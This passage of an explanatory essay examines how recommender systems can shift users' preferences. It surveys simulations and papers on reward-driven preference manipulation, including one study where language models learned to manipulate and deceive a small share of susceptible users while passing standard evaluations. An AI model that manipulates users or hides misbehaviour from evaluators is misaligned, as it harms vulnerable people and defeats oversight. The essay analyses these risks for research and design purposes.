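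In the remaining cases, the nudge creates or changes the preference. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan, and she likes it. She would also have liked an expensive plan if she had started with that one, so her employer can't use her approval to decide which plan to give her. Ruth's approval has the same problem if she would have been equally pleased with Petra after using a feed that favoured Petra.

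Sunstein accepts this, citing the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He concludes that such cases require some direct inquiry into people's welfare. The standard of people's own approval can still rule out results that they dislike. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise find that the standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way.

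The economist Robert Sugden, to whom Sunstein was replying, sees a deeper problem. Sunstein assumes that people's judgements are settled once a nudge has worked. In one of his examples, a patient called Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor has stressed what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines Thomas reading about the risks on a website just before the operation and wishing he had refused. If Thomas's judgement depends on the context, we cannot use it to choose between contexts. Similarly, Ruth might prefer the runners while looking at their photos but prefer Petra after an hour on the phone with her, and a company that asked her only inside the app would get only one of these answers.

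Even lasting approval of a choice can be a bad reason to make it. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a woman who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waited three months to conceive, there would be no such risk. She should wait, even though she would love a child conceived now and be glad she hadn't waited.

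An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after their preferences change. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a government nudges someone who doesn't want children into adopting a child. Asking at both times would block this, but Pettigrew does not think it is enough. It would also let Ruth's earlier self veto every new interest she didn't already want to have, including running.

### What Ruth would have wanted without the system

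We can avoid relying on Ruth's changed judgement by comparing her preferences with a no-system baseline, which is how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Whether the feed contributed to the loss depends on whether she and Petra would have stayed close without it after Ruth moved to Bristol.

But a difference from the baseline is not necessarily a harm, because the baseline may be bad. Without the app, Ruth might have spent two years alone in a new city and grown used to it, which would itself be a case of sour grapes. Or suppose the friend she drifted away from was Anna, who used guilt to get her way. A system that kept Ruth's preferences near the baseline would have preserved that friendship.

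We also have to decide which of a person's preferences to use in the comparison. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Ruth's case is the reverse, since she would prefer whichever friends she had. In both cases, the preferences we would use to judge a life change with the life itself. Bykvist argues that this can even lead to incoherence if a person's preferences determine which life is better for him and his desires determine what is good for him.

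The baseline also needs a definition. It could mean no Facebook, or Facebook with the newest posts first, which would favour the runners if they post more than Petra. It could also mean removing the app for Ruth alone or for everyone. If only Ruth left, she might miss invitations that her friends now send through it. These versions could produce different friendships, so a company that reports a small effect should say which baseline it used.

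### Whether Ruth would accept the process

Ruth may be glad of her new friends but still object to how she made them. Pettigrew similarly distinguishes being glad of a choice from being glad that someone nudged you into it, since many people want to make their own decisions even if that means making some mistakes. Ruth's objection would rest on a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may be changed. She might welcome introductions to people who share her interests but reject a feed that hides old friends' posts because they get few clicks.

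This standard allows for learning, because Ruth can agree to meet new people without knowing whom she will end up liking. It also identifies what she objects to, so the company could keep the introductions and change the ranking. But her view of the process may itself have been shaped by influence, like the obedience of the wife in Friedman's example. After two years with the app, Ruth may think it normal for software to decide which friends she hears from. Asking her early and again later would at least show whether her view had changed.

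Researchers also have to be careful how they ask people about self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question set a low bar and began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, though it could add up to almost 6% in a year if they were all different people.

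Acceptance also doesn't guarantee a good result. The people Nguyen's relative travelled with, for example, had chosen their Fitbits. Ruth could understand the feed completely, agree to it, and still end up worse off. She would have less to complain about because she had agreed, but on a hedonist or objective theory her loss would be just as large.

### The friend who was dropped

A change in what Ruth wants also affects Petra. Pettigrew notes that philosophers who discuss the choice to become a parent usually ask whether it would be good for the parent and leave aside the child. Asking only whether the change is good for Ruth leaves out Petra in the same way. Ruth's preferences have adjusted to the new situation, but Petra may still want her friend back. If so, she has an unfulfilled desire, she may be unhappy, and she has lost a friendship, so she could be worse off on all three theories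 of welfare even though Ruth approves of the change.

Petra may still care about Ruth even though she has been silent. Like many of the people Aknin and Sandstrom studied, she may hope to hear from her friend but hesitate to write first. Ruth and Petra could each be waiting for the other, while the feed treats their lack of contact as a lack of interest.

Petra has no right to Ruth's evenings. People are free to drop their friends, and if Ruth had met the runners at work, Petra might have been sad without having been wronged. Her complaint would be that the platform made her less visible for a reason that neither woman knew about or would have accepted. Colin also has a stake, since he may have been lonely before Ruth joined the club. His gain might even be larger than Petra's loss, but it would not compensate her.

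Giving users control over their own feeds would not fully solve this problem, because Petra can't change Ruth's settings and may not know why Ruth stopped replying. A platform that surveyed only the people whose feeds it had altered would not hear from Petra about being dropped by Ruth.

Petra may adapt too. After a year without a message, she might decide that Ruth was never much of a friend. Neither woman would then want the friendship back or complain in a survey about losing it, even if both would have been happier had they stayed in touch.

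## Simulated recommenders that shift preferences, and one trained not to

A recommender could make Ruth lose interest in Petra even if nobody at the platform wants that. If Ruth's tastes respond to what she sees, software built to maximize clicks over a year may get more clicks by changing her tastes than by serving the ones she has.

### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose the feed shows Ruth 100 posts a week, either all from her old friends or all from the running club. She clicks on 30% of her old friends' posts and, at first, on 20% of the club's. Each week of club posts raises her click rate for them by ten percentage points, until it reaches 60%.

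A system that maximizes only the current week's clicks shows her old friends' posts every week, because they get 30 clicks and the club would get 20. After ten weeks it has 300 clicks. A system that maximizes the ten-week total shows her the club from the start. It gets 20 clicks in the first week, ten fewer than the other system, but then gets 30, 40 and 50, and 60 in each of the last six weeks, for a total of 500.

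Engineers call the first system myopic, or short-sighted. They usually build the second kind with reinforcement learning, and set how much the future counts with a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ:

total = clicks this week + γ × clicks next week + γ² × clicks the week after + …

With γ at 0, the system is short-sighted. At 0.5 it still picks posts from Ruth's old friends, but at 0.9 it switches to the club. The calculation doesn't include whether Ruth is better off. It also assumes that a feed can change her tastes this much, which is the hardest thing to establish about real people.

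Some tastes are more profitable than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

Many commercial systems still optimize for short-term results. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in long-term recommendation, but says that moving an existing system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. Some engineers openly try to build users' habits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system by Maystre and colleagues that forecasts the strength of a user's listening habit with an item. Its designers believed that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping such habits form.

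### Two early simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied software that is rewarded for predicting clicks accurately. It can improve by making better predictions or by making users easier to predict. They asked whether software designed to be short-sighted would stay that way.

Their simplest test was a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and when trained in the ordinary way, such learners almost never did. But they often cooperated when the researchers trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate collected more points over time, so they were more likely to be copied, even though each learner's own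 reward still didn't include future points.

The researchers then simulated a news site. Whenever the software put an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic rose. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Compared with ordinary training, having 20 recommenders compete in this way made predictions accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the site's audience usually consisted of a single type of reader.

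Krueger and colleagues say they built the shift into the environment. Any recommender would have changed these readers, so the finding is only that the training method affected how much they changed. They also tried moving each recommender between separate copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

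*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender of political articles. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also added a rule that articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

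The software's only data were its past recommendations and users' clicks. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rule didn't affect centrists, and the software gave them what they already liked.

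The software discovered this strategy without being told about the rule, but the researchers had deliberately built the rule into the simulation. They based it on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and acknowledge that they greatly simplified it. They also chose a learning method that is mathematically certain to find the best strategy eventually. The simulation therefore shows which strategy works best if people react this way, but does not test whether they do.

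More surprisingly, repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a crude alternative earned a similar number of clicks. The alternative recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. A system may therefore learn to change its users even when the company would lose little by not doing so.

Real users might also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who opposes a policy and keeps seeing articles in favour of it. Her opinion moves towards the articles if she clicks on everything, as users in some earlier models do, but returns to where it started if she clicks less and less.

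### Predicting the shift before launch

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning such rules from records of what a platform showed people and what they chose. A company could then estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before launching it.

The first step is to train a neural network on those records. Given a user's history, the network estimates what the user now prefers. A formula then turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice:

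chance of choosing an item ∝ share of such items on offer × e^(β × value of the item to the user)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently people choose what they value. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's choices, without any direct data on their preferences.

The second step is to simulate future interactions. The new recommender offers a list, the network predicts the user's choice, and the software adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs shows how preferences are likely to change. A variant of the method works backwards to estimate what a user preferred at the start, then predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

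The third step is to define "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, the user's initial preferences and how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations. The second approximates the no-system baseline.

The last step is to train the new recommender to stay close to both. At each moment, it receives this reward:

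reward = value to current preferences + a × value to initial preferences + b × value to no-system preferences

Carroll and colleagues set a and b to 1. The formula resembles Pettigrew's weighting of a person's different selves, except that one of these selves, the user who had seen random posts, never existed. The penalty applies to items that the other two versions of the user would not have valued. For Ruth, the system would lose points for filling her feed with running posts if neither the Ruth who first joined nor the Ruth who had seen random posts would have cared for them, but not for showing a post from the club that all three Ruths would enjoy.

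### What happened to the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check the method, so they simulated the users too. Each taste and each item is a point on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. An item that matches the taste exactly is worth 1, one at a right angle to it is worth 0, and one on the opposite side of the circle is worth −1.

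Users started with tastes around 130° and gradually came to prefer the kinds of items they expected to see, an idea borrowed from economics. With random recommendations, most users' tastes drifted towards 80°. But the researchers made users with tastes near 270° choose more consistently, which produced more engagement, so a system could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes towards 270°.

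Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, when they would otherwise have drifted to 80°, and it now shows an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under the user's current preferences, −0.77 under their original ones and −0.98 under the ones they would have drifted to. The reward is the sum of these values, −0.75, even though the user now likes the item very much.

The table compares four recommenders by the total value of the items people chose. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

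| | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value to initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value to no-system preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. It did so by driving people towards 270°, where they chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly, so making a recommender short-sighted reduced the problem without removing it.

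With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept people much closer to both reference points. Its high sum is weak evidence of success, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. Their plots of where users' tastes ended up are better evidence. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the ordinary short-sighted system achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would probably matter to a company that relies on advertising.

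These figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train on the network's imitation of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised system still did far better on the true measure, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made that system look much less harmful than it was.

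The network also had unusually helpful training data. About 40% of the lists in it were the same as those of the random recommender whose effects the network later had to predict. Commercial platforms rarely show people random items, so they would have less to learn from.

### Preferences that nobody can observe

The method depends on the formula that connects preferences to choices, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this formula would be difficult to design for real people. In the formula, choices depend only on the product of consistency and value. If Ruth values the club's posts mildly but chooses very consistently, she clicks just as often as if she valued them highly but chose erratically. Clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide in advance how consistent people are.

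When Carroll and colleagues tested the network with a somewhat wrong formula, it still estimated preferences almost as well as a method given exact information about how the users' preferences changed. Larger errors in the formula made the estimates worse. A wrong formula also predicted choices less well, which would give a company some warning, but not if two formulas predicted the same clicks and implied different preferences.

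For example, if Ruth replies to Colin only out of politeness, a formula that counts every reply as a sign of liking would still record growing fondness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they use "preference" to mean whatever drives a person's behaviour at that moment, which may not be what the person wants in the long run.

A change in behaviour may also mean that someone has learned what they liked all along. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the same kind of control over what people experience can either help them discover their preferences or mislead them. In its model, people learn most when they try one thing at a time. If Ruth only goes running with Colin, she may not find out whether she enjoys running or Colin's company.

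### Who decides what is safe

The penalty also requires judging which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who can see everything and freely chooses how her preferences develop. Since nobody can collect data on such a person, they substitute someone who sees random items. But random posts could make Ruth give up on the feed, and it's not obvious that the resulting tastes would be more her own.

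The initial preferences are just as debatable, because a system that relied on them alone would be designed to keep Ruth as she was on the day she joined. If she joined after years on another platform, a recommender may already have shaped those preferences. Combining the two reference points hedges against the faults of each, but no data can justify the choice to set both weights to 1.

Carroll and colleagues treat the safe set as a short list of changes that are probably harmless, and they expect the method to penalise some good changes too. If Ruth would never have discovered running without the feed, her new interest counts against the system however much it improves her life. They suggest investigating large departures from the safe set, which is easier to defend than treating them as proof of harm.

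Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. The penalty does the latter. A system with an incentive to preserve Ruth's preferences might hide a friend's good argument from her, while a system with no incentive either way would have no reason to stop the argument from changing her mind. Removing the incentive to change preferences is a more attractive alternative in principle, but the failure on the simulated news site suggests that it is hard to do.

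### Susceptible users

A system can treat a few people badly and still look good on average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, the software behind chatbots, to earn approval from simulated users, some of whom would approve of harmful answers. The models learned to give harmful answers to those users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

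The models behaved badly only when what users revealed about themselves contained certain cues, so standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Filtering the training data helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the result did not require planning far ahead. When the researchers tried sequences of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Other language models played the users, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people also reward bad answers.

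A friend-suggestion system could have the same problem. If late-night suggestions harmed 20 lonely people in every 1,000 and left the rest unaffected, average satisfaction in a survey would barely change. To detect the harm, a company would have to look separately at the people most likely to be harmed, and it might not know who they are.

### Tests with real users

Meta trained two versions of a chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users can attach to its answers (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers randomly assigned Meta's users to one of these versions or to an ordinary one. The more strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary one, or roughly 28 extra per 100,000 messages.

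The system's helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also started saying goodbye for no reason, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This is good evidence that training on approval changes how a system treats real people in areas where they may be emotionally involved. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences changed, and people may have liked the warmer tone from the start.

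Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of changing preferences in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The study's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up the ratings a person gives in a category between a period of unusually high interest and one of unusually low interest. A higher total is meant to show that the person had to do more to signal a change of taste.

The barrier rose over the two decades, even after Rystrøm allowed for how many books people rated. However, it can be measured only for people whose preferences did change, about 50,000 of some 15 million, so it would miss anyone the recommendations had kept from changing at all. The data also don't record what Amazon recommended, so the rise could have other causes.

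*User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) found no clear change on Goodreads, a book review site, around the time it introduced recommendations in 2011. The variety of genres in users' activity declined gradually after 2012, which could reflect the recommendations, the growing catalogue or readers settling into their tastes.

Large experiments are possible. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that Netflix randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million and showed each group more of one kind of title for five weeks, to measure how recommendations shift viewing between titles. To find out whether tastes had changed, Netflix would also have had to give everyone the same recommendations afterwards and check whether the groups still chose differently.

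A short test may also miss part of the effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment and concludes that standard tests are insufficient because they measure users' immediate responses but not how users and the system keep reacting to each other.

Simulated users based on language models are cheaper, but can't replace such experiments. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The language model may have reproduced what people have written about the effects of repeated exposure, and the paper calls for further validation.

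None of this research shows that a recommender in commercial use has learned to change people's preferences because doing so increases its reward. The experiment on X found that a ranked feed changed some opinions, but it could not show whether those changes increased the software's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans set a strict test for this. A system exploits its influence on preferences if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if it had no such influence. Nobody can train a system under that condition outside a simulation.

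A company could partly test whether a recommender's planning horizon changes what users want. It could randomly assign users to a short-sighted or a long-horizon recommender for a year, then give everyone the same feed. If the two groups still wanted different things months later, the longer horizon would be the likely cause.

Even that experiment would be harder to interpret on a social network than on Netflix. The simulations recommend articles or abstract items, which stay the same however people respond to them, whereas Petra may post less once Ruth stops answering. A model trained on Ruth's history alone could then mistake the drop in Petra's posts for a change in Ruth's taste.

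## Which of a user's preferences a system should serve

Even a company that could perfectly track changes in Ruth's tastes would have to decide which ones its recommender should serve. When she joined, Ruth wanted to stay close to Petra, and two years later she prefers the runners. The company could fill her feed with either Petra's posts or the club's and claim to be giving her what she wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier preference and her current one. It may also have influenced the change. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that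 soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions whose results are partly random. Their version has five parts:

- s is the state of the world, such as who is on Ruth's friend list and what they have posted.
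- θ is Ruth's state of mind, meaning everything that affects how she rates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a is the system's action, such as putting the club's posts first.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world, s′, and a new state of mind, θ′.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward, or how highly someone in state of mind θ rates what happened.

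In the ordinary version, θ never changes, so there is one set of ratings, and the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the one with the highest expected total rating. Here, an action can change both the world and how Ruth rates it. Even if we treated her state of mind as part of the world, somebody would still have to decide whether her past, present or future self should rate each step.

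Sometimes one policy is best according to every set of preferences a user could come to have. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous". A system counts as influencing a user if her states of mind differ from what they would have been without it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows.

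| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings, each reflecting his state of mind at the time. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20, while showing him the theories scores −100 and then 100, a total of 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theories scores 100. Converting him gives the higher total over three or more steps, and over ten steps it scores 800 instead of 100.

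This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the person's average rating would be higher in the second state, a system that maximizes the sum of momentary ratings and looks far enough ahead will always move the person there.

Even if Bob's later enjoyment is real, adding his ratings to show that it outweighs his earlier objection assumes that 100 means the same to both Bobs. This is the difficulty Paul raised about comparing a person's selves. Carroll and colleagues also give an example where the sum overrides a preference that both selves share. In one state of mind, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other, the ratings are 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, yet the system still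 influences them because all the ratings are higher in the second.

Bob couldn't protect himself by exaggerating his ratings either. If he rated the theories at −1,000 in his natural state, he could rate them at 1,000 after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she would be too tired to welcome it.

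In an invented example closer to social platforms, Colin was very shy before he joined the running club, and an app could either encourage him to meet people or leave him alone. Shy Colin rates encouragement at −100 and being left alone at 10. Meeting people makes him sociable, and he then rates encouragement at 100 and being left alone at −100. From the third step on, the sum favours encouraging Colin, just as it favoured converting Bob.

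Many people would want the app to encourage Colin, who is shy, but would not want a recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A program that has only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't help Colin become less shy without also converting Bob.

One objection is that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether the theories are false and whether Colin has often wished he were less shy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends partly on such gaps, but they doubt that designers could fill them all. A platform mostly records clicks and replies, which contain little of this information. Even with better records, someone would have to decide how much each fact counts. Encouraging Colin might also be wrong, since he may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

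### Eight possible targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight alignment targets, which are different answers to whose ratings the system should serve. In the table, R(t; θ) is the rating that someone in state of mind θ gives to step t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t and ends in state θₙ. Where chance is involved, the system maximises the average result.

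| Target | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The person living through each moment rates it | The system can gain by changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final | Σ R(t; θₙ) | People often judge better with hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) | There seems to be no reason to change the person | It can lock people in, or make them miserable |
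| Natural-shift | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the states of mind likely at step t without the system | People can change as they would have anyway | It can still reward harmful influence, and ignores better ways to change |
| Constrained | Σ R(t; θₜ), provided that θ develops exactly as it would without the system | It rules out influence | It also rules out welcome influence |
| Short-sighted | R(t; θₜ) for the next step only | The system gains nothing from later changes | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
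| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ*), where θ* is a state of mind chosen as the right one | It works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make the choice |
| Better by every reachable standard | For every θ the person could reach, Σ R(t; θ) must be at least as high as with inaction | No version of the person is worse off than with inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

The final target gives a system even more freedom to influence people than the momentary one. It would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because he would rate conversion at 100 after being converted but would rate inaction at only 10 if left alone. Judging a change only by whether people approve of it afterwards has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk in training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because a chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or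 hiding information.

### How serving initial preferences can lock a person in

Serving people's initial preferences seems like the obvious remedy. It works for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes. It will then keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest in them, it will push him back toward them, since only his original ratings count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Updating the system regularly may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants more of the same.

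In a less extreme example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. He has unhealthy habits of thought and approves of them when the chatbot learns his preferences. Without the chatbot, he would have come to question these habits, but it keeps encouraging them because he originally rated such encouragement highly.

A system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them away from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player who cares only about delivering plates would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it once. A robot partner that serves the player's initial preferences has an incentive to prevent this, and could block the way to the pot. A feed that served only Ruth's initial preferences could likewise have an incentive to hide Colin's invitation to go running.

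Serving initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that they stay the same. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

The natural-shift target, which the 2022 training method used as one of its two reference points, allows for more growth. If Charlie would have outgrown his habits without the chatbot, his later, wiser ratings count. But it wouldn't help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry if nobody had interfered. It also gives no weight to improvements that only the system could bring about, so if Colin would have stayed shy on his own, only his shy ratings count.

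A system could avoid these problems by serving the preferences a user has in the right state of mind, if somebody knew which one that was. One proposal is to serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody has been in that state of mind, so a designer would have to guess what someone in it would want. The choice can also harm the user. If the designer picks the ambitious Derek, the system again turns him into the unhappy poet.

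### Looking less far ahead

A short-sighted system wouldn't convert Bob, since the first step carries a penalty of 100 and the system ignores the later gains. But some influence raises reward immediately. In another example, a misleading headline gets a higher rating than honest news the first time, then leaves the user disillusioned with everything the site recommends. A short-sighted system chooses the headline, which a system with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

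No planning horizon is safe in general. In one of their numerical examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less each step, so the reward eventually becomes negative. Influence gives the higher total if the system looks 6 to 15 steps ahead, but not if it looks less far or further. A company that extended its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore make a slower kind of influence worthwhile, such as building an addictive habit.

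It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, so each prediction depended on the videos that would follow. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session, even though an engineer could sincerely describe it as short-sighted.

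### Why the cautious rules often permit only inaction

Two of the targets restrict influence directly. Under the constrained target, the system may please Ruth at each moment only if her states of mind still develop exactly as they would have without it. It could save her time by finding a post she was already looking for. It couldn't suggest Colin if that would lead her to love running, no matter how grateful she would be.

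The most cautious target, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves, allows some influence. The system can only use a policy that the person would rate at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Among those policies, it chooses one for which no alternative would be rated higher in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of Pettigrew's before-and-after test for nudges.

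In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook would prefer cooking, and the one who becomes a teacher would prefer teaching, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare. In his natural state, Bob prefers inaction to conspiracy theories at every step, so by that standard any influence is worse than none, which leaves inaction as the only policy. This seems right for Bob, but the same reasoning would let Colin's shy self veto every introduction.

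The rule becomes stricter the more a system can change people, because every version of a user that the system could produce gets a veto. If a feed could make Ruth despise her old friends, it could remind her to call Petra, one of them, only if the Ruth who despised them would approve.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct target when preferences change. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the examples show that each target can fail but not how often it would fail on a real platform. The eight targets don't include every possibility, but Carroll and colleagues also looked briefly at other ways to balance a person's different selves, such as methods economists use to balance the interests of different people, and these seemed no better.

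They remain fairly optimistic, because people manage to help each other without solving this problem. A friend can coax Colin along to one run, watch how he gets on and drop the subject if he hates it, all without a formula for weighing his future selves. But the friend can see Colin's face, has known him for years and is dealing with one person, advantages that a recommender serving millions lacks.

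### Asking people what they want to want

One way to distinguish Bob's case from Colin's is to ask each of them whether he wants to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without learning people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences). Bob would probably say that he doesn't want to become someone who enjoys conspiracy theories. Colin might say that he dreads meeting people and wishes he didn't.

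People can have wishes about the preferences they already have and about those they would like to have in the future. A person who loves a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and clicks alone can't distinguish them from someone who simply loves it. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so that he doesn't miss out on mushroom dishes. A recommender that never showed him a mushroom recipe would trap him in a preference he wants to lose.

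*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls wishes about how preferences change "preference-change preferences". An example is not wanting a feed to hide old friends' posts. The model with changing rewards can express such wishes only indirectly, because its ratings apply to what happens in the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a better version would let people rate the change from one state of mind to another.

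Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before it changes someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes. If it detected Ruth's new habits, it might ask her, "You seem to prefer the running club to your old friends. Is that right?" Even if she answered yes, the question might make her notice that she hadn't spoken to Petra for a year.

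To ask for consent, the system must predict the change, which is difficult. No single post made Ruth turn from Petra to the runners, so there was no obvious moment to ask. If the app asked about every small effect, she would soon agree to everything to make the questions stop.

The answers may also be unreliable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying their reasoning by considering fewer factors, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. A system should arguably follow a considered change of mind and ignore an answer someone gave because they were tired, but it can't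 easily distinguish the two from the choices alone.

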